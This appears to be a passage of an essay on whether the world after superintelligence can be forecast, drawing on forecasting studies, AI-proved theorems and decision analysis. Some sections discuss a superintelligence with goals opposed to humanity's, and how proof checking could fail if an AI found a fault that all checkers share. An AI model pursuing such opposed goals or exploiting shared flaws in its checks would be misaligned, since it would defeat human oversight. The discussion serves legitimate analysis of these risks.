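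A superintelligence by definition far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but the definition doesn't give the size of the gap, and there is no record of past games from which to estimate it. The definition also doesn't specify the opponent. If two superintelligences with opposed goals are equally capable, the top row of the table applies, and a human spectator should expect a score of 0.50 for each. Elo ratings also assume that both players begin with the same pieces. A champion who starts without a queen may lose to someone with a much lower rating, and a superintelligence that runs on a few computers, with people in control of the electricity, might be at a comparable disadvantage.

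The chess example therefore best supports a narrow forecast. If a superintelligence and humanity wanted incompatible things, had similar resources and competed directly, the superintelligence would probably win. This nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence, but it gives people a reason to avoid such a contest, or at least not to give up their advantages beforehand. Whether the contest would happen depends mainly on what the superintelligence wants, which the chess example takes as given.

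### Predicting, checking and understanding

In 2026, AI systems that were not superintelligences proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. The results show that predicting a stronger mind's work, checking it and understanding it are separate abilities.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

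Whether or not anyone foresaw the date, most mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, partly because computers had confirmed trillions of cases. They could correctly predict this piece of future knowledge because Bernhard Riemann had already stated it. MacIntyre's point about the wheel still applies to the ideas in the proof, since anyone who could have described all of them in 2025 would have proved the hypothesis then. The mathematicians could also have been wrong. Many computer scientists had been similarly confident about the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI refuted it less than a month earlier, as Fortnow (October 2026) described.

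According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person who spent ten seconds on each line and worked eight hours a day, every day, would need about 16 years to read it. But Lean's community certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. The checking program needs no mathematical insight, because it only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the final statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far less work than finding a proof.

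People can learn from a certificate that a theorem is true without learning why. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both the first version and a shorter one of 76,000 lines, posted on November 25. At the same reading speed, the shorter version would take less than a month to read, so the length of the first may have had little to do with the difficulty of the ideas. The checks don't establish how many people understand either version.

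There is better evidence that people understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a certificate from Lean, and Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

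People who had been unable to find the proof could follow it once they had it. This counts against the goldfish comparison, since no explanation would help a goldfish. But it is only one case, and a favorable one, because people had posed the question in concepts they had invented, and a proof breaks an argument into steps that someone else can follow. A superintelligence might pose its own questions and might act on reasons it never writes down.

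People also manage without full understanding in much of ordinary life. In the September 1998 email discussion of Vinge's ideas, Damien Sullivan remarked that no single person was said to understand a Boeing 747 completely. Passengers still reasonably expect it to land at the right airport, because so many flights have.

People can use checking, which normally comes after the work, to make a forecast in advance. Suppose a journal announces that it will publish an AI's theorems only if several independent checkers accept the proofs. Readers then know, before the AI has written anything, that the theorems it publishes next year will almost certainly be correct. They don't know what the theorems will say, and they might not understand them. This is a conditional forecast of the sort Popper allowed. It doesn't depend on how much smarter the AI is than its readers, unless the AI finds a fault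 that all the checkers share.

Engineers can extend this method to some computer programs by requiring a proof that a program meets its specification. The method works only where people can state exactly what they want and a machine can confirm that they got it. If a superintelligence drafted a new constitution, lawyers could check the text for contradictions, but no program could prove that the country's citizens would still be free in a hundred years.

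## What the record of forecasts shows

If forecasts become less reliable as progress speeds up, those made in fast periods should be less accurate than those made in slow ones. The ideal test would score the same kinds of forecast, made in the same way, in both, but nobody seems to have run it. Instead, the evidence consists of some famous predictions that people can now check, a few studies that scored forecasts properly, and, since 2022, a fairly good record of forecasts about AI.

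### Von Neumann's and Vinge's own forecasts

In 1955 von Neumann made forecasts for 1980 and the decades after it. He was most accurate about automation, writing that there was "no doubt" that computers would control industrial processes and help to plan logistics and economies, as they now do. He was least accurate about energy, which he thought might be free within a few decades, with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. Utilities still charge for electricity, and people burn far more coal and oil than they did in 1955.

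Deliberate control of the climate has not arrived either. Some governments seed clouds to make rain, but nobody can weaken a hurricane on demand or choose a region's temperature. Von Neumann was also too optimistic in thinking that scientists would soon predict the effects of such interventions in detail.

Von Neumann was more perceptive about carbon dioxide. He wrote that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. That was probably too high for 1955, when the warming was closer to half a degree, but he had the mechanism right. The world has since warmed by roughly two degrees more. He mentioned the warming only as evidence that small changes to the air could shift the climate. He expected people to change the climate deliberately, but most of the change they have caused so far was unintended.

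Von Neumann thought the effects of technology on society were much harder to foresee than the technology itself. His own essay doesn't support this very well, because two of his boldest forecasts about technology failed. He declined to predict whether there would be a war before 1980, which was the main political question, so his accuracy on it can't be judged.

Von Neumann was less cautious in private. Around 1930 he worked out that about forty junior lecturers in Germany were hoping for some three professorships over the next three years. He also felt that coming political events would make intellectual work there very difficult. He took a visiting post at Princeton in 1930, three years before the Nazis came to power. Ulam called most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War "amazingly correct." After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely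 likely to follow almost immediately, but it never came. Ulam suspected that he relied too much on game theory and expected events to be more rational than they are. All of this comes from a friend's memory, and there is no list of the forecasts, so it can't show how often von Neumann was right.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising it within thirty years. As Vinge expected, it did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. AI systems now surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they do not far exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

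Even in 2030, people may find it hard to agree on whether Vinge's forecast was right. He counted people working closely with computers as one route to superhuman intelligence, and he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get a perfect score on any written intelligence test. On a loose reading, superhuman intelligence had almost arrived when he made the forecast.

Some of his smaller predictions are easier to check. He expected automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs, and it has, but the mass unemployment he also expected has not followed so far. He thought that improving human intelligence with computers would "very likely" be a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than building an AI, but so far the reverse looks true. He also wrote that if a singularity was impossible because brains were far more powerful than most people believed, computer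 hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds stalled around then, but chips kept improving in other ways for many years.

### Why good evidence about long-range forecasts is rare

A few famous predictions can't show how well people forecast, because anyone can pick the ones that suit their case. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, searched for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and paid for a new study of them. His main finding, reported in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), was that it is difficult to learn much from any of this evidence.

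Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that by 2000 automation would have progressed to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines," but it is unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else that existed in 2000, would count. Other forecasts are precise. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Both forecasts were close, but they are only two examples, and both extended trends that change slowly.

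Even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90 percent. Muehlhauser also found few comparisons with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, so nobody could tell whether the forecasters had done better than that. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their work.

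Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics. He once concluded that they could predict nothing ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. But he had also asked a few dozen people for forecasts 25 years ahead, the last of which became possible to score in 2022.

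### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether various countries would lose territory to a secession or have their borders redrawn.

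The researchers used the *Brier score*, which is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, and a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1. They also scored a "base rate" forecast, which gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the event later happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those shares.

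| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate further into the future, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. At 25 years, experts on nuclear weapons had half the error of the base rate, while the border forecasts barely beat it. On average, the nuclear experts had given a 72 percent chance to the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9 percent to those that didn't. Specialists in borders did no better than anyone else.

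This is real skill at predicting events this far ahead, which many people had doubted was possible. But Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made the test easier by asking fairly easy questions about a calm period. They deliberately chose things that change slowly. Their scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so they told anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent to round it down to zero, and zeros made up 65 percent of all answers.

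Forecasters' scores also depend on the one course history happened to take. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. Since nobody did, the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse despite knowing more. A long record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of who is right about a rare and drastic event such as the arrival of superintelligence.

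The study also compares short forecasts with long ones, rather than slow periods with fast ones, so it can't show whether faster progress makes forecast accuracy decline sooner. It does support Hanson's view that accuracy declines with longer horizons at different rates for different subjects.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is a better place to look for that, because it has improved very quickly and people have been recording probability forecasts about it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war, or "superforecasters," who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They spent four months trying to change each other's minds about threats to humanity, but neither group moved the other much, according to *Subjective-probability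 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, those that had been resolved by 2025. The worst miss was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. On three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given AI a 7 to 20 percent chance of reaching the scores it did, and experts 21 to 44 percent.

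The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't simply underestimate new technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

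Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

Another group made much more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

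| At the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard math problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, then 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, then 72% after a new model | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Computer-security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
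| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were generally good, but the forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, and partly because many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. Public concern rose far less than forecasters expected. These misses fit von Neumann's opinion that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself, and they fit it better than his own forecasting record does.

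The forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions likewise had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-range risks. Neither group's results give much reason to trust the best short-range forecasters about superintelligence.

### Forecasts that expired early

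In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of several hundred experts and superforecasters for regular forecasts about AI. An early question was when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In answers collected between August 18 and September 15 of that year, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that this would happen by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

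OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The experts had called the event more likely than not, so the outcome alone doesn't prove them wrong, but the early date is harder to reconcile with their forecast. If a 60 percent chance were spread evenly over fifteen years, the chance in any one year would be about 6 percent. The experts probably thought the later years were more likely, which would make their figure for the first year even lower.

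People betting play money on the site Manifold had thought it could happen sooner. In a copy of Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* from no later than July 2025, they gave it a 31 percent chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the small group answering *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median date of December 2035. But that question requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, so it may stay open for some time. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) describes a dispute about who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, but this doesn't affect the panel's question, since help from AI was enough.

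The panel had a similar experience in the spring of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of software tasks that an AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began on April 20, the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to slightly more than double, to 3.4 hours, by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, roughly double the best result from less than three weeks earlier.

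One forecaster expected faster progress than most people did but also underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the forecast, which used METR's easier standard of 50 percent success. By that standard, the best model could handle tasks of about five hours. Extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up, and a month later thought even that was too low.

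The same panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that by 2100 most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, and there is a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the 80 percent by the 25 percent gives very roughly a one in five chance by 2039. On these figures, what Vinge predicted will not happen by 2030, the end of his window. But the same experts' shorter-range forecasts became outdated so early, and they had already raised their estimates of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

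(People also misread such surveys. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the experts' "odds" of rapid progress by 2030 as 23 percent. The question had asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, which is a prediction about opinions. The institute corrected its own wording after readers pointed this out, as the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows.)

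### The scenario AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write, came out in April 2025 and described AI's development month by month, with superintelligence by the end of 2027. Because the scenario is specific, people can compare it with events as they happen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same team, makes this comparison and concludes that reality was moving "about 70-90% as fast" as they had predicted.

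This error is smaller than most critics of the scenario would have expected. At 90 percent of the predicted speed, something due 32 months after publication, in December 2027, would arrive in the spring of 2028. At 70 percent, it would arrive in early 2029. These dates assume that the pace stays the same, but the scenario reaches superintelligence through a sharp speedup that was not yet due at the time of the grading.

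The speedup depends on AI making AI research go faster, which the scenario calls uplift. Its predictions of uplift for 2025 did badly. This surprised one reader who commented on the grading at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, because the length of task that AI could handle had been growing quickly. If uplift doesn't always rise with task length, then accurate predictions of test scores don't confirm the predicted speedup, which is the part of the scenario that matters most.

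### From 5 percent to 97.6 percent

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly forecasts about a single test can go wrong. It is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take a specialist days to solve. When the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI systems solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

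The first year's forecasts were reasonably accurate. In a small Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, bettors gave an even chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 10 and 20 percent. The best score on December 21 was 18.8 percent, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025).

The second year's were not. In early 2026, bettors in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year. By spring, new scores had shifted some probability from the middle of the range to the upper half, but the chance of 90 percent or more was still 4 percent.

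Errors in the benchmark may explain part of this miss. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems across all of FrontierMath. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, an AI that solves it gets no credit, so a score above 90 percent may have been nearly impossible on the old version. Anyone who suspected this had a good reason to bet against such a score. The scores from 2025 and September 2026 therefore aren't strictly comparable, though corrections of this kind couldn't account for most of the rise. Metaculus also had a question about Tier 4 but annulled it, so those forecasts will never be scored.

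### Wrong dates and wrong directions

Most of these errors were about timing. Forecasters in 2022 expected AI to get better at mathematics, but it did so years sooner than they predicted. Von Neumann and Good, by contrast, expected things too soon. Shifting every forecast earlier or later wouldn't fix this, since the same forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 also overestimated green hydrogen.

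Errors about direction have been rarer than errors about timing, but worse. Under the 1960 population formula, growth would keep speeding up, but it slowed. Many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was false. People who planned around either would have had to abandon their plans, while people who planned for AI to win a math medal in 2030 only had to move their plans forward.

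Forecasters don't deserve much credit for getting AI's direction right, though. Test scores almost never fall, because a laboratory can keep using its old model. A wrong date can also do as much harm as a wrong direction if preparations take a long time. A government that expects an AI capability in 2035 and needs six years to write and enforce rules for it will start in 2029, which is too late if the capability arrives in 2026.

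Some evidence suggests that forecasts of AI got worse as progress sped up. One-year forecasts of test scores did well in 2025, but several forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date by May or September. We would expect this if the difficulty claim were true, and we would also expect roughly this if forecasters could see about one doubling ahead and the doublings came faster. But the evidence covers only a few measures, with different forecasters each year, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed than one that is coming true. World population did not become harder to predict over the same period.

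### Whether AI can lengthen foresight

AI is hard to forecast, but it can also make forecasts. If it became much better at forecasting than people, it might be possible to predict further ahead than now, even while the world changed faster.

On questions about politics, economics and current events, the best human forecasters were still ahead in the most careful comparisons. Metaculus has had AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists the average difference in score for four quarters, where a negative number means that the AI systems did worse:

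| Quarter | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The gap did not shrink over that year, although the intervals overlap too much to say that it grew. These figures end before the large advances of 2026. Metaculus's newer leaderboard still ranked the professionals above every individual AI system when the analysis appeared.

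Several papers have claimed that AI already matches superforecasters. They mostly tested it on questions whose answers were already known, so the AI could have come across the answers by accident, either in its training data or through a web search that turned up an article written afterwards. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these results as inconclusive.

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's predictions of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary left out important qualifications in the full report, and argued for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it may be right about combining them. Averages of many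 forecasts usually beat individual ones, and AI systems may make different mistakes from people.

The clearest way to test this is to record forecasts before the events and wait for the outcomes. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares AI systems' forecasts of political events with those of experts and Metaculus in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The group keeps the questions visible after they resolve or lapse, so nobody can remove failed forecasts unnoticed.

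Weather is the clearest case in which AI already lets people predict further ahead. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in Nature whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that by early September the model had predicted that season's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days.

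An extra day of warning matters a lot when a city needs two days to evacuate, but it is hard to gain because the atmosphere is chaotic. If errors double every two days, forecasters have to cut their initial errors by about 30 percent to gain one day, and then by another 30 percent to gain the next.

Hurricanes suit AI forecasting partly because there are decades of detailed records to train on, whereas there are no records of what follows superintelligence. The physics of the atmosphere was the same in 1990 as it is now, so data from old storms helps predict new ones. Forecasters also learn within days whether a forecast was right.

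Most importantly, people, unlike hurricanes, can change what they do in response to a forecast, and this can make an accurate public forecast impossible. Suppose a health ministry will buy a vaccine if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 50 percent or more. The chance is 10 percent with the vaccine and 90 percent without it. Then any number the forecaster announces will be wrong. If the number is 50 percent or more, the ministry buys the vaccine and the true chance is 10 percent. If it is lower, the ministry does nothing and the true chance is 90 percent.

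In other cases, more than one forecast can be right. Suppose depositors will empty a bank as soon as the announced risk of failure reaches 30 percent. The true risk might be 5 percent if the announced figure is lower than 30, and 80 percent otherwise. Forecasts of 5 percent and 80 percent would then both be accurate. The forecaster's choice between them affects whether the bank survives, and better data about the bank won't make that choice easier.

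A forecast can sometimes be correct even when people react to it. Suppose the ministry buys vaccine in proportion to the announced risk, so that each percentage point announced lowers the true chance by half a point from 90 percent. Then a forecast of 60 percent is correct, because it lowers the chance by 30 points, from 90 to 60. But the forecaster can find that number only by knowing how the ministry will respond. The forecaster facing the all-or-nothing ministry could have published two correct conditional forecasts, 90 percent without the vaccine and 10 percent with it.

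The same arithmetic would apply to a superhuman forecaster. It would also face rivals, since a company that uses AI to predict a competitor's next move has to allow for the competitor doing the same. Unlike better weather models, which don't make storms develop faster, better AI may well speed up some of the things people most want to forecast, such as research, trading and war.

Von Neumann's essay suggests that hurricane forecasting depends heavily on the fact that forecasts don't affect the storms. He thought climate control might one day let people weaken hurricanes or change their paths. If he had been right, a forecast that a storm would hit Miami would give someone a reason to turn it away, and forecasters would have to predict the actions of governments as well as the wind.

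## How to decide when the future is hard to foresee

To choose between two actions, people need only some reason to think one will turn out better. A doctor can't tell which of two smokers will get lung cancer, but she can advise both to quit because she knows quitting lowers the risk. The impossibility claim implies that people can never have such a reason for preferring one action over another based on its effects after superintelligence, while the difficulty claim implies only that good reasons will be harder to find.

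### Whether there is any point in steering

A small calculation makes Bostrom's 1998 objection, that the impossibility claim leaves people no reason to steer, more exact.

Suppose a good outcome is worth *V*, and its chance is *p* under one policy and *q* under another. Choosing the first policy over the second is then worth (*p* − *q*) × *V*. Someone who thinks the future is impossible to predict can't justify any figure for *p* − *q*, or even say whether it is positive or negative. But someone who thinks prediction is only difficult might estimate the difference at 0.01, and even one percentage point is worth a great deal of work if the outcome would last for millions of years.

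Someone who believes the future after superintelligence is impossible to predict could still care when it arrives. People who enjoy their lives might want to delay an unknowable change, and people who are dying might want to hurry it. But someone with this belief would have no reason to care who built the first superintelligence, or for what purpose. Vinge did care, and wrote in his NASA paper that people could set the singularity's initial conditions so that it did less harm. That makes sense only if people can foresee something about how those conditions affect what follows.

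The difficulty claim doesn't answer Bostrom in every case. Suppose a government is deciding whether to slow down its country's AI laboratories. A delay would give them time to make their systems safer, but it might also let a more careless rival abroad take the lead. If nobody can tell which effect is larger, the government is in the position Bostrom described on that question, though it may know much more about other questions, such as whether to protect the laboratories from thieves.

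Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God." He thought the claim also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson quoted him with approval and called the word "unknowable" a "mental block."

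But a belief can discourage people and still be true. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, which gave people a good reason to stop looking for one. Nobody has proved that the world after superintelligence is unknowable, so anyone who stops thinking about it for that reason is stopping too early.

Saying that the future is very hard to predict can end thought and discussion about as effectively as saying that nobody can know it. But someone who thinks a question is merely hard has a reason to work on it and to look for easier questions that would help with the same decision.

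### Von Neumann's small decisions

Von Neumann concluded in 1955 that the only remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions," made day to day or perhaps year to year. He thought it unreasonable to ask for "a complete recipe" in advance and named only the qualities people would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence." He also advised against taking either present difficulties or proposed reforms too seriously.

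Deciding one step at a time requires little foresight, because people who can decide again tomorrow don't need to see much further ahead. But it works only if they can repair their mistakes. A government can end a bad subsidy the next year, but it can't undo a nuclear war. Even if each decision independently has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance of getting a hundred in a row right is only 37 percent.

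People also need time to react, as von Neumann knew from his military work. In his article on atomic defense, he warned that even defenders who could counter every one of an enemy's fifty tricks would have to do so "almost at the very instant they occur." If machines come up with new tricks much faster than people can respond, waiting to act could be fatal.

Von Neumann's most hopeful argument was that the human species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a species that had survived its earlier tests could look back on them.

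### Planning for several futures

In his September 1998 message to the email discussion, Vinge listed three cases "for planning purposes": the singularity might not happen or might not be recognizable, it might come suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), or it might come gradually (a "soft takeoff").

He thought there was a high possibility of a hard takeoff with AI. Tools that improve human intelligence might develop slowly and then take off explosively, and they could "sneak up on us" from research that didn't seem relevant to the public. If people and machines grew together into a larger system, he thought the takeoff would probably be very gentle. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this merging had already happened centuries ago.

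A planner can use such a list without knowing which case will come true, by scoring every plan in every case. The scores in this example are invented, and 10 is the best possible:

| Plan | No singularity | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and adapt | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Prepare broadly | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Prepare only for a sudden change | 3 | 5 | 7 |

If the three cases are equally likely, preparing broadly has the highest average score. Its worst score is also better than the worst score of any other option. If "no singularity" and "gradual" are equally likely, broad preparation still has the highest average score until the chance of a sudden singularity passes about 57 percent. So a planner who can't say whether that chance is 5 percent or 50 percent can still choose. But the scores are forecasts, and someone who accepted the impossibility claim couldn't fill in the last two columns.

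Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to broad preparation, which they call resilience. They favor policies that would help in many possible futures, including ones in which they are wrong about AI. For example, they want more technical experts in government, better reporting of accidents, and stronger defenses against cyberattacks. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few organizations, because a failure at any one of them could then affect everyone.

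Some policies can't do well in every future, however, and access to AI is the hardest case. If AI is a normal technology, wide access lets many people find its weaknesses and build defenses. But suppose anyone who runs a system has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. With ten operators, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent, and with a hundred it is 63 percent. So a government has to judge which kind of future is more likely before deciding how widely to share such a system. Resilience also works only if society survives the shock and can learn from it.

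### What has to come early

Some decisions can't wait until the future is clearer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses these decisions and considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) includes the idea of such rapid progress in a summary of what many people who work on AI safety believe.

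At that pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb would have lasted about eight months. Governments would not speed up to match. Suppose a treaty takes six years to negotiate, and the first signs of a danger usually appear ten years before the danger itself. Diplomats then have four years to spare. If technology moves ten times faster and diplomacy doesn't, the signs appear one year ahead and the treaty comes five years too late.

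MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can leave some problems until more capable AI can help solve them, but not problems for which the chance to act will have passed by then. A technical question, such as how to detect a new virus, may well be easier to answer with better AI. But if lock-in is possible, later governments might be unable to reverse a choice about who controls the most powerful systems and what goals those systems have. If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence's goals would largely determine the long-run outcome, people have the most influence before anyone builds it.

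Not knowing the future can even help. Two companies with an equal chance of winning a race may both promise to share the gains. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to make that promise.

But early preparations may target the wrong thing. A government that wrote detailed AI rules in 2015 might well have covered self-driving cars and missed chatbots. This risk favors early steps that don't depend much on how AI develops, such as training inspectors or deciding who has the authority to order a halt.

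### A limit on AI's lead

Another approach is to limit AI so that people can continue to foresee its effects. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which supported limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI's essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

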